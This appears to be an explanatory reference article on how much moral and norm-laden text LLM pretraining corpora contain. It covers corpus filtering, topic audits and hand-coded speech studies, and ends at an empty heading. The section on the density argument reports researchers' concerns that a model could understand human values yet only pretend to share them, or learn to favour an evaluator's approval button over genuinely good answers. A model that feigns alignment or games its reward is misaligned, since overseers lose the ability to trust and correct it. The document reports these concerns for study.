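# Measuring how much moral and norm-laden content pretraining corpora contain

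## What is counted, and why the share of moral text matters

Developers first train a large language model to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. They later teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse a request. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, including recipes, product listings, match reports, sermons, legal notices and arguments about household chores. Some of this text passes moral judgment, and some of the rest relies on rules about how people should behave. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the corpus does either, using word lists, hand coding and trained classifiers. The answer matters to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

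### From web crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. Raw snapshots are full of menus, gibberish and repeated pages, so corpus builders filter them heavily. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes how several teams did this. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from a single 2019 snapshot. Its builders kept only English pages and lines that ended in punctuation, dropped short lines, discarded any page with a word from a "bad words" list, and removed repeated three-line passages. Dolma's builders applied similar rules to the part of their corpus that comes from Common Crawl, plus a filter for toxic language.

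FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots. Penedo and colleagues extracted text from the raw pages, blocked adult sites, kept only English text, and applied rules against repetitive and low-quality writing, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced that to 20 trillion, and further filters, some borrowed from C4, reduced it to 15 trillion. They also released FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as highly educational.

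Dolma holds about 3 trillion tokens and C4 about 156 billion. One percent of FineWeb is 150 billion tokens, roughly as much text as all of C4. A person reading eight hours a day at an ordinary pace would need about 2,500 years to read those 150 billion tokens.

The filters may well change how much moral text remains. C4's punctuation rule alone removed around 30% of tokens when Penedo and colleagues applied it to the same 2019 snapshot. Prose about how people behave presumably passes such a rule more often than price lists do.

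### The density argument

Alignment researchers used to worry about how to write down human values for a machine. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall a common example from 2016, in which a cleaning robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. A reward for a clean room is easy to specify, but all the common sense that goes with it looked very hard to specify. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned from vast quantities of human writing that a phone probably belongs to somebody.

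The density argument holds that people write about values constantly, so a system that learns to predict what people write will learn their values along the way. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) gives a short version. Millidge argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children, for example, know what they want well before they can get it, and in AI training the reward model (the component that scores a system's answers) is often a small addition to a far larger network. On this view, values are computationally simple, and a model learns them with almost no extra effort because "there is ample data to learn them from". Millidge supports this claim about the data only with a parenthetical remark that humans love to discuss values, and gives no figure.

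Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued along similar lines in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, though they stress the simplicity of values. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a critical reply, quotes the key passage, which argues that values cannot be very complex because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them, and children learn them within a few years. If values are simple, a corpus with very little moral text might be enough to teach them, but the quantity matters a lot if they are intricate and full of exceptions.

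Harry Law's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), an essay for the Cosmos Institute, goes further and hardly relies on moral discussion. Law argues that ordinary language is full of norms. Someone who makes a promise takes on a commitment, someone who is accused is expected to answer, and someone who offers an excuse admits that a standard exists. A Reddit post calling taxes dumb contains no moral philosophy, but a model trained on millions of posts like it learns what people complain about and how others respond. Law concludes that text is "saturated with evaluative structure" and that later training mostly selects among tendencies formed in pretraining.

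Confidence in the conclusion varies a good deal. In an earlier essay, *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth asked whether a powerful enough learner would pick up human values unsupervised, and put the chance of aligned AI by that route at about 10%. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso is "fairly convinced" that alignment is happening by default, arguing that models learn good and bad from pretraining and need only a modest push afterwards.

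The main reply accepts that AIs will learn human values from text but denies that this does much to align them. Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), says Belrose and Pope conflate the claim that an AI will be able to figure out what humans want, which Soares says nobody ever disputed, with the claim that it will care. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* guesses that a description of human values would fit in under a gigabyte and that a smart AI would find them easy to understand, which would also make it easier for the AI to pretend to share them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise says the main obstacle is not that AIs misunderstand what their supervisors want.

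Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), adds that even an excellent grasp of human values won't keep a model aligned with them if the training signal systematically favors answers that look good to evaluators over answers that are good. A model may also have learned in pretraining that its overseers have a thumbs-up button. If pressing the button and pleasing the human always coincide during training, Marks doesn't think it obvious which of the two the model will come to value.

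Pope replied in the comments under *Quick takes* that Soares had misread the essay's claim, which was about the order in which a model learns concepts and how easily it can connect them to its decisions. Pope maintains that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so a model would become aligned well before it became capable enough to be dangerous. Law raises the problem in another form, saying that being able to play saints and villains equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. Law answers that the actor at least knows the saint's part, so later training can select it.

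A count of moral text can't settle this question, but it can test the premise about data. Millidge's version would be hard to defend if moral text were extremely rare, though Law's might survive because it draws on norms that writers never spell out. Soares's argument could stand even if moral text were everywhere. Quantity matters more directly to Pope's version, since a model probably learns early what appears often in its training data. Direct evidence from trained models is limited and mixed. *Are base models aligned by default?*, an informal weekend test, found that larger models lean toward pro-social completions before any later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on documents about aligned AI did not carry over to realistic tests.

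### Four things a count might target

"Moral" is hard to define precisely enough for a count, and the research literature has done little to define it. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 never defined their terms. They also distinguish normative morality, the principles that ought to govern conduct, from descriptive morality, the code that a society, group or person holds. Counts of web text use, or should use, the descriptive sense. A post that condemns interracial marriage is moral content just as much as one that condemns racism, so a large amount of moral judgment in a corpus doesn't mean that the judgment is good.

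Even within the descriptive sense, a researcher could be looking for at least four different things. A few sentences about a wedding can illustrate them.

| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgment | "It was cruel of him to mock the groom's stammer." |
| Thin morality | "He's not a good guy." |
| Stated non-moral norm | "Guests should reply by the date on the invitation." |
| Norm taken for granted | "She saw the bride's mother staring and went to change out of the white dress." |

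An explicit moral judgment says that an act, a person or a practice is morally good or bad, and often gives a reason, such as cruelty. Thin morality is general evaluation that names no particular value. The two overlap ("what he did was wrong" is both), but the difference matters in practice because a method that looks for words about cruelty, fairness or loyalty will miss "not a good guy". This reference uses "moral content" for both.

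Norm-laden text is a wider class than moral text. It also includes etiquette, custom and house rules, such as the expectation that a guest reply on time. Where these shade into morality depends partly on who is judging. Leibo and colleagues define normative behavior by how people respond to it, rather than by its content. On their definition, a behavior is normative when a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, which can be expressed in words, encourages it among strangers in a large group. A web comment scolding a wedding guest for wearing white therefore reports a norm and also helps to enforce it.

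The sentence about the dress is the hardest to recognize as norm-laden because it contains no moral word, rule or verdict, and a reader who doesn't know the custom will miss the point. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words as rules, from implicit ones, which nobody can state in a standard form, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Writers take norms of both kinds for granted. The rule about white dresses is explicit, because people can state it, even though the writer had no need to. Law's argument rests heavily on text that leaves its norms unstated, which is the kind keyword searches are worst at finding.

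Most researchers have taken their categories for explicit moral content from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with later additions such as liberty, and explains them as innate, modular foundations that cultures build on in different ways. Of the 92 papers that Vida and colleagues surveyed, 49 based their approach on the theory and 35 used its word list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The theory describes how people make moral judgments and offers no principles for deciding what is right, but Vida and colleagues found that at least one paper got this wrong. Kurt Gray and colleagues dispute the theory's account of the mind, arguing that perceived harm underlies all moral judgment, and Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland have questioned the evidence for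 innate modules.

### The unit decides the answer

Suppose that researchers agree on a definition and apply it without error. They can still report wildly different figures for the same corpus.

Say that 2% of sentences are moral, that each sentence is moral or not independently of its neighbors, and that every document has 50 sentences. The chance that a document contains no moral sentence at all is 0.98^50, or about 0.36. The chance that it contains at least one is

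1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

If every sentence also has 20 words, and each moral sentence contains exactly one moral word, then moral words make up 0.1% of the corpus. The same corpus could accurately be called 0.1%, 2% or 64% moral, depending on whether one counts words, sentences or documents.

In real text, moral sentences are not independent of one another. They cluster in sermons, opinion columns and family quarrels. If 2% of sentences are moral and each document has 50 sentences, the average is one moral sentence per document. The share of documents with at least one moral sentence could then be anywhere from 2%, if the moral sentences fill whole documents, to 100%, if every document has exactly one. The sentence-level share alone is therefore a poor guide to the document-level share, and vice versa.

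The share of documents that contain a moral sentence also depends on their length. Under the same assumption of independence, a ten-sentence page has an 18% chance of containing one, and a 500-sentence page almost certainly does. A filter that drops very short pages, as C4's does, would therefore raise this share even if the share of moral sentences stayed the same.

Counting moral sentences or tokens can understate how much morally relevant text a model learns from, even though these seem like the natural units for the density argument because a model trains on every token. A forum post might spend 49 sentences on what happened at a family dinner and one on who was in the wrong. Only 2% of its sentences are moral, but the other 49 provide the context that makes the verdict instructive.

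### Share, amount and variety

Even a tiny share of a very large corpus is a lot of text. If moral text made up just 0.01% of FineWeb, it would come to 1.5 billion tokens. The amount depends on the size of the corpus as well as the share, since 1% of FineWeb is 150 billion tokens but 1% of the smaller FineWeb-Edu is only 13 billion. Corpora of different sizes can therefore contain the same amount of moral text even when their shares differ widely.

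The amount can also be misleading, because web text is often duplicated. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, 4 trillion tokens remained. Removing them within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion, and they kept that version because models trained on it did better. Much of the difference must be pages that Common Crawl collected repeatedly. An essay on forgiveness left online unchanged for ten years could appear in FineWeb dozens of times, and each copy would add to the amount of moral text without adding new situations.

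The density argument depends most on variety, meaning the range of situations that the judgments cover, because the hope is that a model will judge well in cases nobody has written about. A million pages reciting the Ten Commandments would raise both the share and the amount of moral text but cover only ten rules. A far smaller collection of disputes over inheritances, noisy neighbors, borrowed money and sick parents might teach a model much more about how people weigh competing considerations.

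## What audits of web corpora show about topics, genres and filtering

Researchers began to audit pretraining corpora in earnest around 2021. Most worried about how the text might affect a model, so they looked for hate speech, pornography, personal details and leaked test questions rather than moral judgments. But their audits also describe which kinds of page a corpus contains and which kinds the filters remove, and both affect how much moral text a model is trained on.

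### The early audits

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl, even after filtering. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4 much more fully, examining where its pages came from, what the text contained, and what the filters had removed.

Google's patent archive contributed more tokens than any other website. Wikipedia, newspapers and publishers of open-access science also ranked near the top. In a sample of 175,000 pages, about 51% were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Dodge and colleagues also found machine-translated patents and test questions that researchers use to evaluate models. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned particular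 ethnic groups. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

The audit's sentiment count is its closest measure of moral content, but only a rough one, because words like "delicious" and "tragic" carry sentiment without judging anyone's conduct.

C4's blocklist, which removed pages containing "bad" words, is the part of the audit most relevant to moral text. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the list had more than 400 entries, and engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote it to clean up their search box's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed,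 and the removed pages included legislative debates about same-sex marriage. The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

Dodge and colleagues also published the size of C4 with and without the blocklist. The corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without it, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The blocklist therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens each and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a forbidden word, so novels, court judgments, long personal stories and long comment threads were more likely to be removed than short pages. Much moral discussion probably appears in texts like these. The blocklist also removed pages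 that used a forbidden word while condemning what it stands for, such as a sermon against porn.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, extended this kind of audit to ten corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama. They built one tool for counting across a whole corpus and another for searching it, and ran sixteen analyses, including of document lengths, web domains, duplicates, the most common word sequences, toxic language, personal information and test questions. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. A classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus.

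None of the sixteen analyses measured moral content, and toxicity is a poor substitute for it. A string of insults may express no moral view, while "you should have told your sister before you sold the house" is a moral judgment that no toxicity filter should flag. The search tool could count the documents that contain a phrase such as "morally wrong", but someone would still have to choose the phrases and check how people use them.

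### Twenty-four topics and twenty-four formats

For several years, anyone who wanted to know how much of a corpus came from religious pages or personal blogs had to guess from website names. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) estimated such shares directly. Its system, WebOrganizer, assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as Politics or Food & Dining, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Tutorial. A recipe would count as Food & Dining by topic and Tutorial by format.

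They started with categories from existing web directories and advertising, and had a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, classify sample pages. After reading its answers, they merged or redefined the categories it handled poorly. The final prompt instructed the model to pick the most prominent topic or format of each page. Labeling hundreds of billions of tokens this way would have cost far too much, so they trained small classifiers of 140 million parameters to imitate the large model. They trained each classifier first on a million labels from a cheaper Llama model, then on 80,000 labels from the 405-billion-parameter one.

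On pages where Llama was at least 75% confident in its label, the small classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. Those pages made up 86% of the total for topics and 79% for formats. The match rates measure agreement with Llama rather than with human readers. Errors of this size hardly matter for a broad picture of a corpus.

Wettig and colleagues labeled 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl by topic, after using rules to filter out junk text and removing duplicates. The largest topic, Entertainment, makes up only 8.1% of the corpus. Five topics, which together make up 25.5%, look especially likely to contain moral text: Politics (7.9%), which includes social issues and activism; Literature (4.9%), which includes philosophy, literary criticism and linguistics; Religion (4.8%); Social Life (4.8%), which covers family, friends and relationships;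 and Crime & Law (3.1%).

Formats are less evenly distributed. Personal Blog accounts for 22.9% of the corpus, about twice the share of the next largest format, Product Page (11.5%). Comment Section, which includes discussion forums, makes up 8.3%, Creative Writing 1.9% and Q&A Forum 0.8%. About a third of the corpus therefore belongs to formats in which people tell stories, argue or ask one another for advice. This is consistent with the density argument, though a personal blog may contain little moral content.

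### Why the 25.5% is not a bound

The 25.5% figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of moral text, because it measures only what pages are about. Some pages in the five topics make no moral judgments, such as a list of religious service times, and some pages on other topics make many, such as a sports column on doping.

Let *a* be the share of text in the five topics that is moral, and *b* the share in the other nineteen. The moral share of the whole corpus is then

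0.255*a* + 0.745*b*.

Wettig and colleagues did not measure the moral share of the text in the five topics (*a*) or in the other nineteen (*b*). If *a* were 10% and *b* were 5%, about 6.3% of all the text would be moral, far below the five topics' 25.5% share of the text, and nearly 60% of the moral text would lie outside those topics. Because the other nineteen topics are about three times as large, they hold most of the moral text whenever *b* is more than about a third of *a*. A definition broad enough to count every passage that rests on an unstated norm could also raise the total well above 25.5%.

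WebOrganizer's rules place some moral text outside the five topics. Financial crime falls under Finance & Business, so an article denouncing a pension fraud does not count as Crime & Law. Veterinary science falls under Health and pets under Home & Hobbies, so arguments about when to put down a sick dog presumably fall under one of those two. A quarrel over cheating at a board game goes under Games. Since each page gets only one topic, a long post about a kitchen renovation that ends with a complaint about a dishonest builder counts entirely as Home & Hobbies.

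Topic and format are nearly independent across the corpus, so multiplying their shares gives a rough estimate of how much text combines a given topic and format. Forum and comment pages about family and relationships would make up around 0.4% of the corpus (4.8% × 8.3%), or about 800 million of its 200 billion tokens. These pages are where ordinary people on the web most obviously tell each other how to behave. The estimate may be off because some topics favor particular formats.

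Later audits have labeled far more text, again mostly by subject. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) covers 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. Every document has labels in twelve categories, including a subject code from a free equivalent of the Dewey Decimal System used in many libraries. Dewey's system files ethics under 170, and codes like this let a researcher retrieve all the pages labeled with a subject through a short database query. Such a query showed that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. A similar query for ethics would find lecture notes on Kant but miss the page about the dishonest builder. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) estimates how the text from each of 5,954 locales divides among 14 cultural topics. This kind of audit can show whether people in two regions who share a language write about different things, but not how often they pass judgment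 on those things.

### How quality filters change the mixture

Before training on web text like the 200 billion tokens that Wettig and colleagues labeled, most developers now also apply a quality filter, a program that scores pages and keeps the best. Wettig and colleagues tried two popular filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter imitates the ratings that Llama-3-70B gave web pages for educational value. The DCLM filter, from the DataComp-LM project, gives higher scores to pages whose wording resembles a reference set. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, that set combines instructions and answers written for training chatbots with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

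For each filter, Wettig and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion tokens or 15% of the corpus, and looked at how the mixture had changed.

| Topic or format | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
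| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| *These five topics together* | 25.5% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter barely changes the five topics' combined share, but Social Life loses almost three quarters of its share while Religion gains about 70%. The share of comment sections falls by half, and that of essays, editorials and memoirs (Nonfiction Writing) doubles. Training text selected this way would contain more writing about moral traditions and much less in which people work through problems in their own lives. The DCLM filter barely changes Social Life's share, raises that of comment sections by half and almost triples that of creative writing. If the rough multiplication above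 still holds after filtering, comment and forum pages about relationships make up about 0.55% of the DCLM selection but only 0.06% of the FineWeb-Edu one, a ninefold difference between two filters applied to the same corpus.

A topic's share of a corpus can rise while its amount of text falls. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised religion's share from 4.8% of 200 billion tokens to 8.1% of 30 billion, but it removed three quarters of the religious text. It also removed about 96% of the Social Life text.

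These shifts understate what a filter does, because it also selects among pages with the same labels. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages, mixed in the same proportions of topics and formats that each filter had produced. Copying the proportions recovered 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of the DCLM filter's, so most of the DCLM filter's benefit came from which pages it selected within each category. Nobody has checked whether the religious pages that filters keep contain as much moral judgment as those they remove. A filter for educational value probably scores an encyclopedia article on Leviticus higher than a sermon telling the congregation to repent, and WebOrganizer would label both as Religion.

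Developers can also change the mixture on purpose. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different blends of topics and used the results to predict which blend would do best on a given test. The predicted best blend for MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, had 0.1% Social Life and 26.3% Science & Technology. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the best blend had 6.1% Social Life. They warn that such predictions are noisy and may not carry over to larger models. Still, a developer who tuned a corpus mainly to exam questions might remove nearly all text about family and friendship without considering morality.

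### Filters against harmful text

Many developers also filter for harm, which might affect moral content more directly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches. Early developers mostly avoided harmful content by using sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and books, or pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones compared pages with trusted sources, ran toxicity classifiers, or blocked particular words and websites. A few relied on human reviewers, and some said only that they followed an internal safety policy.

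Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of English pages from Common Crawl, of about 100,000 pages each. To see whose presence the filters reduce, they counted the mentions of identifiable people that each one removed. The word list used to filter C4 removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% for every group. Filters that compared pages with a trusted source removed 11% to 17% of mentions when the source was Wikipedia and 33% to 45% when it was a collection of pages popular on Reddit.

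The comparison counts mentions of people, not moral judgments, but it suggests that quality filters change the training data much more than harm filters do. The harm filters may still matter more than the amount of text they remove implies, because they remove text about sensitive subjects. Someone who describes being abused, or quotes a slur to condemn it, uses the same words as an abuser. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists to individual sentences, but C4's builders deleted the entire page, so one quoted slur could remove a whole argument against it from C4.

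### What the crawl leaves out

Web corpora lack some text even before filtering. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 300 billion pages, growing by three to five billion a month, with Blogspot and Wikipedia among its most frequent domains. The crawl has no pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media, including the private groups and chats where people carry on many of their everyday disputes.

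In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report based partly on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, the archive's main engineer rejects the common claim that it contains the entire web. Its crawler selects domains mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a domain can be reached by following links. A domain's score is the sum of 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the number of links it takes to get from the other domain to this one. A domain that links directly to the site therefore adds 1, and a domain two links away adds 1/2. As a result, popular sites appear in every crawl, with many pages each, while obscure ones appear in some crawls and not others. Baack points out that this disadvantages communities that few outside sites link to. The archive also leans toward English because the crawler runs on servers in the United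 States, and sites with several languages often send those servers the English version.

The results in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) are compatible with this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a random sample of a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites. The two had similar topics and languages, except that the crawl had less adult content and more German. Because the comparison was only with popular sites, the match doesn't show that Common Crawl reflects the less linked parts of the web, let alone what people say to each other offline.

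The crawl is changing, too. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the top million sites now block Common Crawl entirely. News sites are especially likely to block AI crawlers. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% blocked the one OpenAI uses to collect training data. The rate was 58% for politically neutral outlets compared with 4.1% for right-leaning ones, and 55.4% for outlets rated high for factual reporting compared with 3.7% for those rated low. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the share of FineWeb's text from highly factual outlets fell by about 41% between 2020 and 2025, while the share of hyperpartisan content grew by about 29% on the right and about 19% on the left. Partisan outlets probably moralize more than neutral ones, so recent crawls might contain more moral text per page of news, with more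 of it written in anger. The researchers didn't test this, but they found politically charged words over-represented in the text still open to crawlers.

The mix of genres and topics also seems to differ between languages. Personal blogs are the largest format in the English corpus that Wettig and colleagues labeled, but *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that news is the most common genre in all seven of its South Slavic web corpora. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) put 8.5% of the text in an Arabic corpus under "Sensitive Subjects", which the paper attributes to the prevalence of religious and political writing. These studies used different classifiers and categories, so their percentages can't be compared directly with WebOrganizer's. They do suggest that the share of moral content measured in English would be a poor estimate for a model trained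 mainly on another language.

### What developers disclose

Applying these findings to a particular model requires knowing what its developer trained it on. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 questions about pretraining. All 41 releases had downloadable weights, and 14 also came with substantial access to their training data and code. On average, Islam and Zaman found satisfactory answers to 8.9 of the 24 questions per release. Developers stated how much data they used for 37 of the releases, but gave an adequate breakdown of the kinds of text in it for only three, all among the 14 more open ones.

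Disclosure hasn't steadily improved either. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion drawn from each, but its later reports have no equivalent list. Stranisci and Hardmeier saw the same trend in harm filtering, which recent reports tend to describe in a generic sentence or two. They found no description of harm filters in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several others. Some companies don't depend on Common Crawl for their web text. Penedo and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers.

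A count of moral text in raw Common Crawl does not describe a model's training data. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on Common Crawl, always in a filtered version. Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens of raw text, had 200 billion left after cleaning and removing duplicates, and kept 30 billion after applying a quality filter, less than 2% of the original. The moral share of that 2% could be much higher or much lower than that of the raw text. Measuring the moral content of a model's training data requires the filtered corpus, weighted by how often each part appears in training, and for most models only the developer could do this.

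## How often people voice moral judgments: hand-coded speech and posts

To measure how often people pass moral judgment, someone has to read each passage and decide whether it contains any, because labels for topic and format don't show this. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, did this for recorded conversations and trained a classifier to do it for Facebook posts. Little of either would end up in a pretraining corpus, but their figures give a rough baseline for how often people moralize unprompted.

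Two groups of Americans, 581 people in all, estimated what share of daily conversations touch on morality. Their average estimate across four versions of the question was 21.5%. One group gave an average of 25.2% when asked directly, but 17.9% when morality was one of 15 topics on a list, below food (22.7%) and well above fashion (8.0%). Coders found moral content in only 4.7% of recorded snippets of talk, and the classifier found it in only 2.2% of posts.

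### Recording people as they talk

The recordings came from the Electronically Activated Recorder, a portable device or phone app that switches on for less than a minute at a time throughout the day. Wearers know they are carrying it but not when it is recording. They stop being self-conscious about the device within about two hours, according to *Cross-species conversations* (2026), a study of how people talk to their pets.

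Atari and colleagues pooled recordings from four earlier projects, whose settings varied. In a meditation trial in Atlanta, described in *Dispositional mindfulness in daily life* (Kaplan, Raison and colleagues, 2018), the app recorded 50 seconds every nine minutes for the first participants and 30 seconds every 12 minutes for later ones, or roughly 9% and 4% of the time. In a project on couples coping with breast cancer, participants could review their recordings and delete any they disliked before the researchers listened. *Conversational Time Travel* (Demiray, Mehl and Martin, 2018) reports that the 51 healthy spouses produced more than 9,000 files and deleted one, though they might still have watched what they said.

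Atari and colleagues used the recordings they had access to, so the 542 speakers were a convenience sample. They were 208 healthy adults from the Atlanta trial, 105 breast cancer patients and partners, 122 adults who had recently separated from a spouse, and 107 people aged 65 or over. All lived in the United States, and most wore the recorder only at weekends. A separation or a serious illness presumably changes what people talk about. Meditation may have done so too, since the speakers talked about purity more often than fairness, and Atari and colleagues attribute this largely to the Atlanta group.

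### What the coders counted

After the researchers dropped transcripts of fewer than three words, 50,961 snippets remained. At least three trained undergraduates read each one, following a coding guide that earlier researchers had used for social media posts. The students first decided whether a snippet was moral, and if so, chose among ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each of the five moral foundations, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. Atari and colleagues added a label for thin morality, which covers general words like "wrong" and "bad". The foundations accounted for 3.9% of snippets and thin morality for another 0.8%, so counting only the foundations would have missed about one in six moral snippets.

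The coders seem to have interpreted the guide broadly. The published examples include "I love you too sweet pea" under care and "Ew. That looks disgusting" under degradation. Neither clearly judges anyone's conduct, so a stricter definition could put the rate well below 4.7%. But the coders worked from transcripts of less than a minute of talk, without tone of voice or what came before. "You let your mother do the dishes" can be a reproach or a plain report, and a coder who can't tell may well mark it non-moral.

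Agreement between coders is hard to measure when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose two coders read 100 snippets and each marks five as moral, three of them the same. They agree on 96 snippets. But if each had marked five at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5 anyway. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, gives credit only for agreement beyond chance, so it comes to

(0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58,

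which looks mediocre for two people who differed on four snippets in a hundred. Atari and colleagues therefore used a prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, which treats chance agreement as 50% however rare a label is. With two labels it equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of items on which the coders agree. In the example it is 0.92.

The adjusted kappa for the recordings was 0.80, which corresponds to agreement on 90% of snippets. Two coders who each marked 5% of the snippets as moral, and never picked the same one, would also agree 90% of the time. The real coders surely overlapped more than that, but the adjusted kappa mostly reflects their agreement that ordinary talk is not moral. The score of 1.00 for subversion probably means only that the coders rarely used the label.

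### Facebook posts

Labeling all 111,886 Facebook posts by hand would have taken too long, so Atari and colleagues had coders label about 7,000 and trained a classifier on those labels. They drew half of the 7,000 at random and half from posts whose wording resembled a list of moral words, because a purely random sample would have contained few moral examples. They trained the classifier, a version of the language model BERT, first on about 35,000 labeled tweets and then on the labeled Facebook posts.

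The classifier flagged 2.2% of the full set of posts. It predicted only the ten foundation labels, so the matching figure for speech is 3.9%. The posts averaged 29 tokens, and their writers had volunteered through a research website about morality, which might be expected to raise the rate. The coders agreed less on the posts than on the recordings, with an adjusted kappa of 0.59, or about 80% agreement. Atari and colleagues advise some caution about the 2.2% estimate. When only about one post in fifty is moral, even a low false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot.

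### Why people report so much more

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, had found a far higher rate. They prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days, asking whether in the past hour they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Participants reported a moral act in 15.3% of 13,240 responses and an immoral one in 13.6%, for a total of 28.9%.

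Atari and colleagues explain the gap mainly by how people answer such questions. When asked about moral events, people search their memory for one, and a few vivid cases make such events seem common. They may also count things they meant to say but didn't, and they may want to be seen as caring about morality. Being asked five times a day could also make them notice more moral events.

These biases are plausible, but the units explain some of the gap too. Hofmann's participants reported on a whole hour, and Atari's coders judged less than a minute. If each snippet of talk had an independent 4.7% chance of being moral, an hour with seven snippets' worth of talk, or about four to six minutes, would contain some moral content with probability

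1 − 0.953^7 ≈ 0.29.

That almost exactly matches Hofmann and colleagues' figure. The match is partly luck, since moral talk clusters and many of the events they counted never came up in conversation. A participant who saw a stranger return a dropped wallet would report it even if nobody mentioned it. Still, the 4.7% figure for snippets is compatible with both the 28.9% figure for hours and the 21.5% estimate for whole conversations. A twenty-minute conversation with one moral remark touches on morality, but most snippets from it would not.

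The snippet rate is more useful for a corpus because it is closer to the share of text. But it counts only what people said aloud.

### What nobody bothers to say

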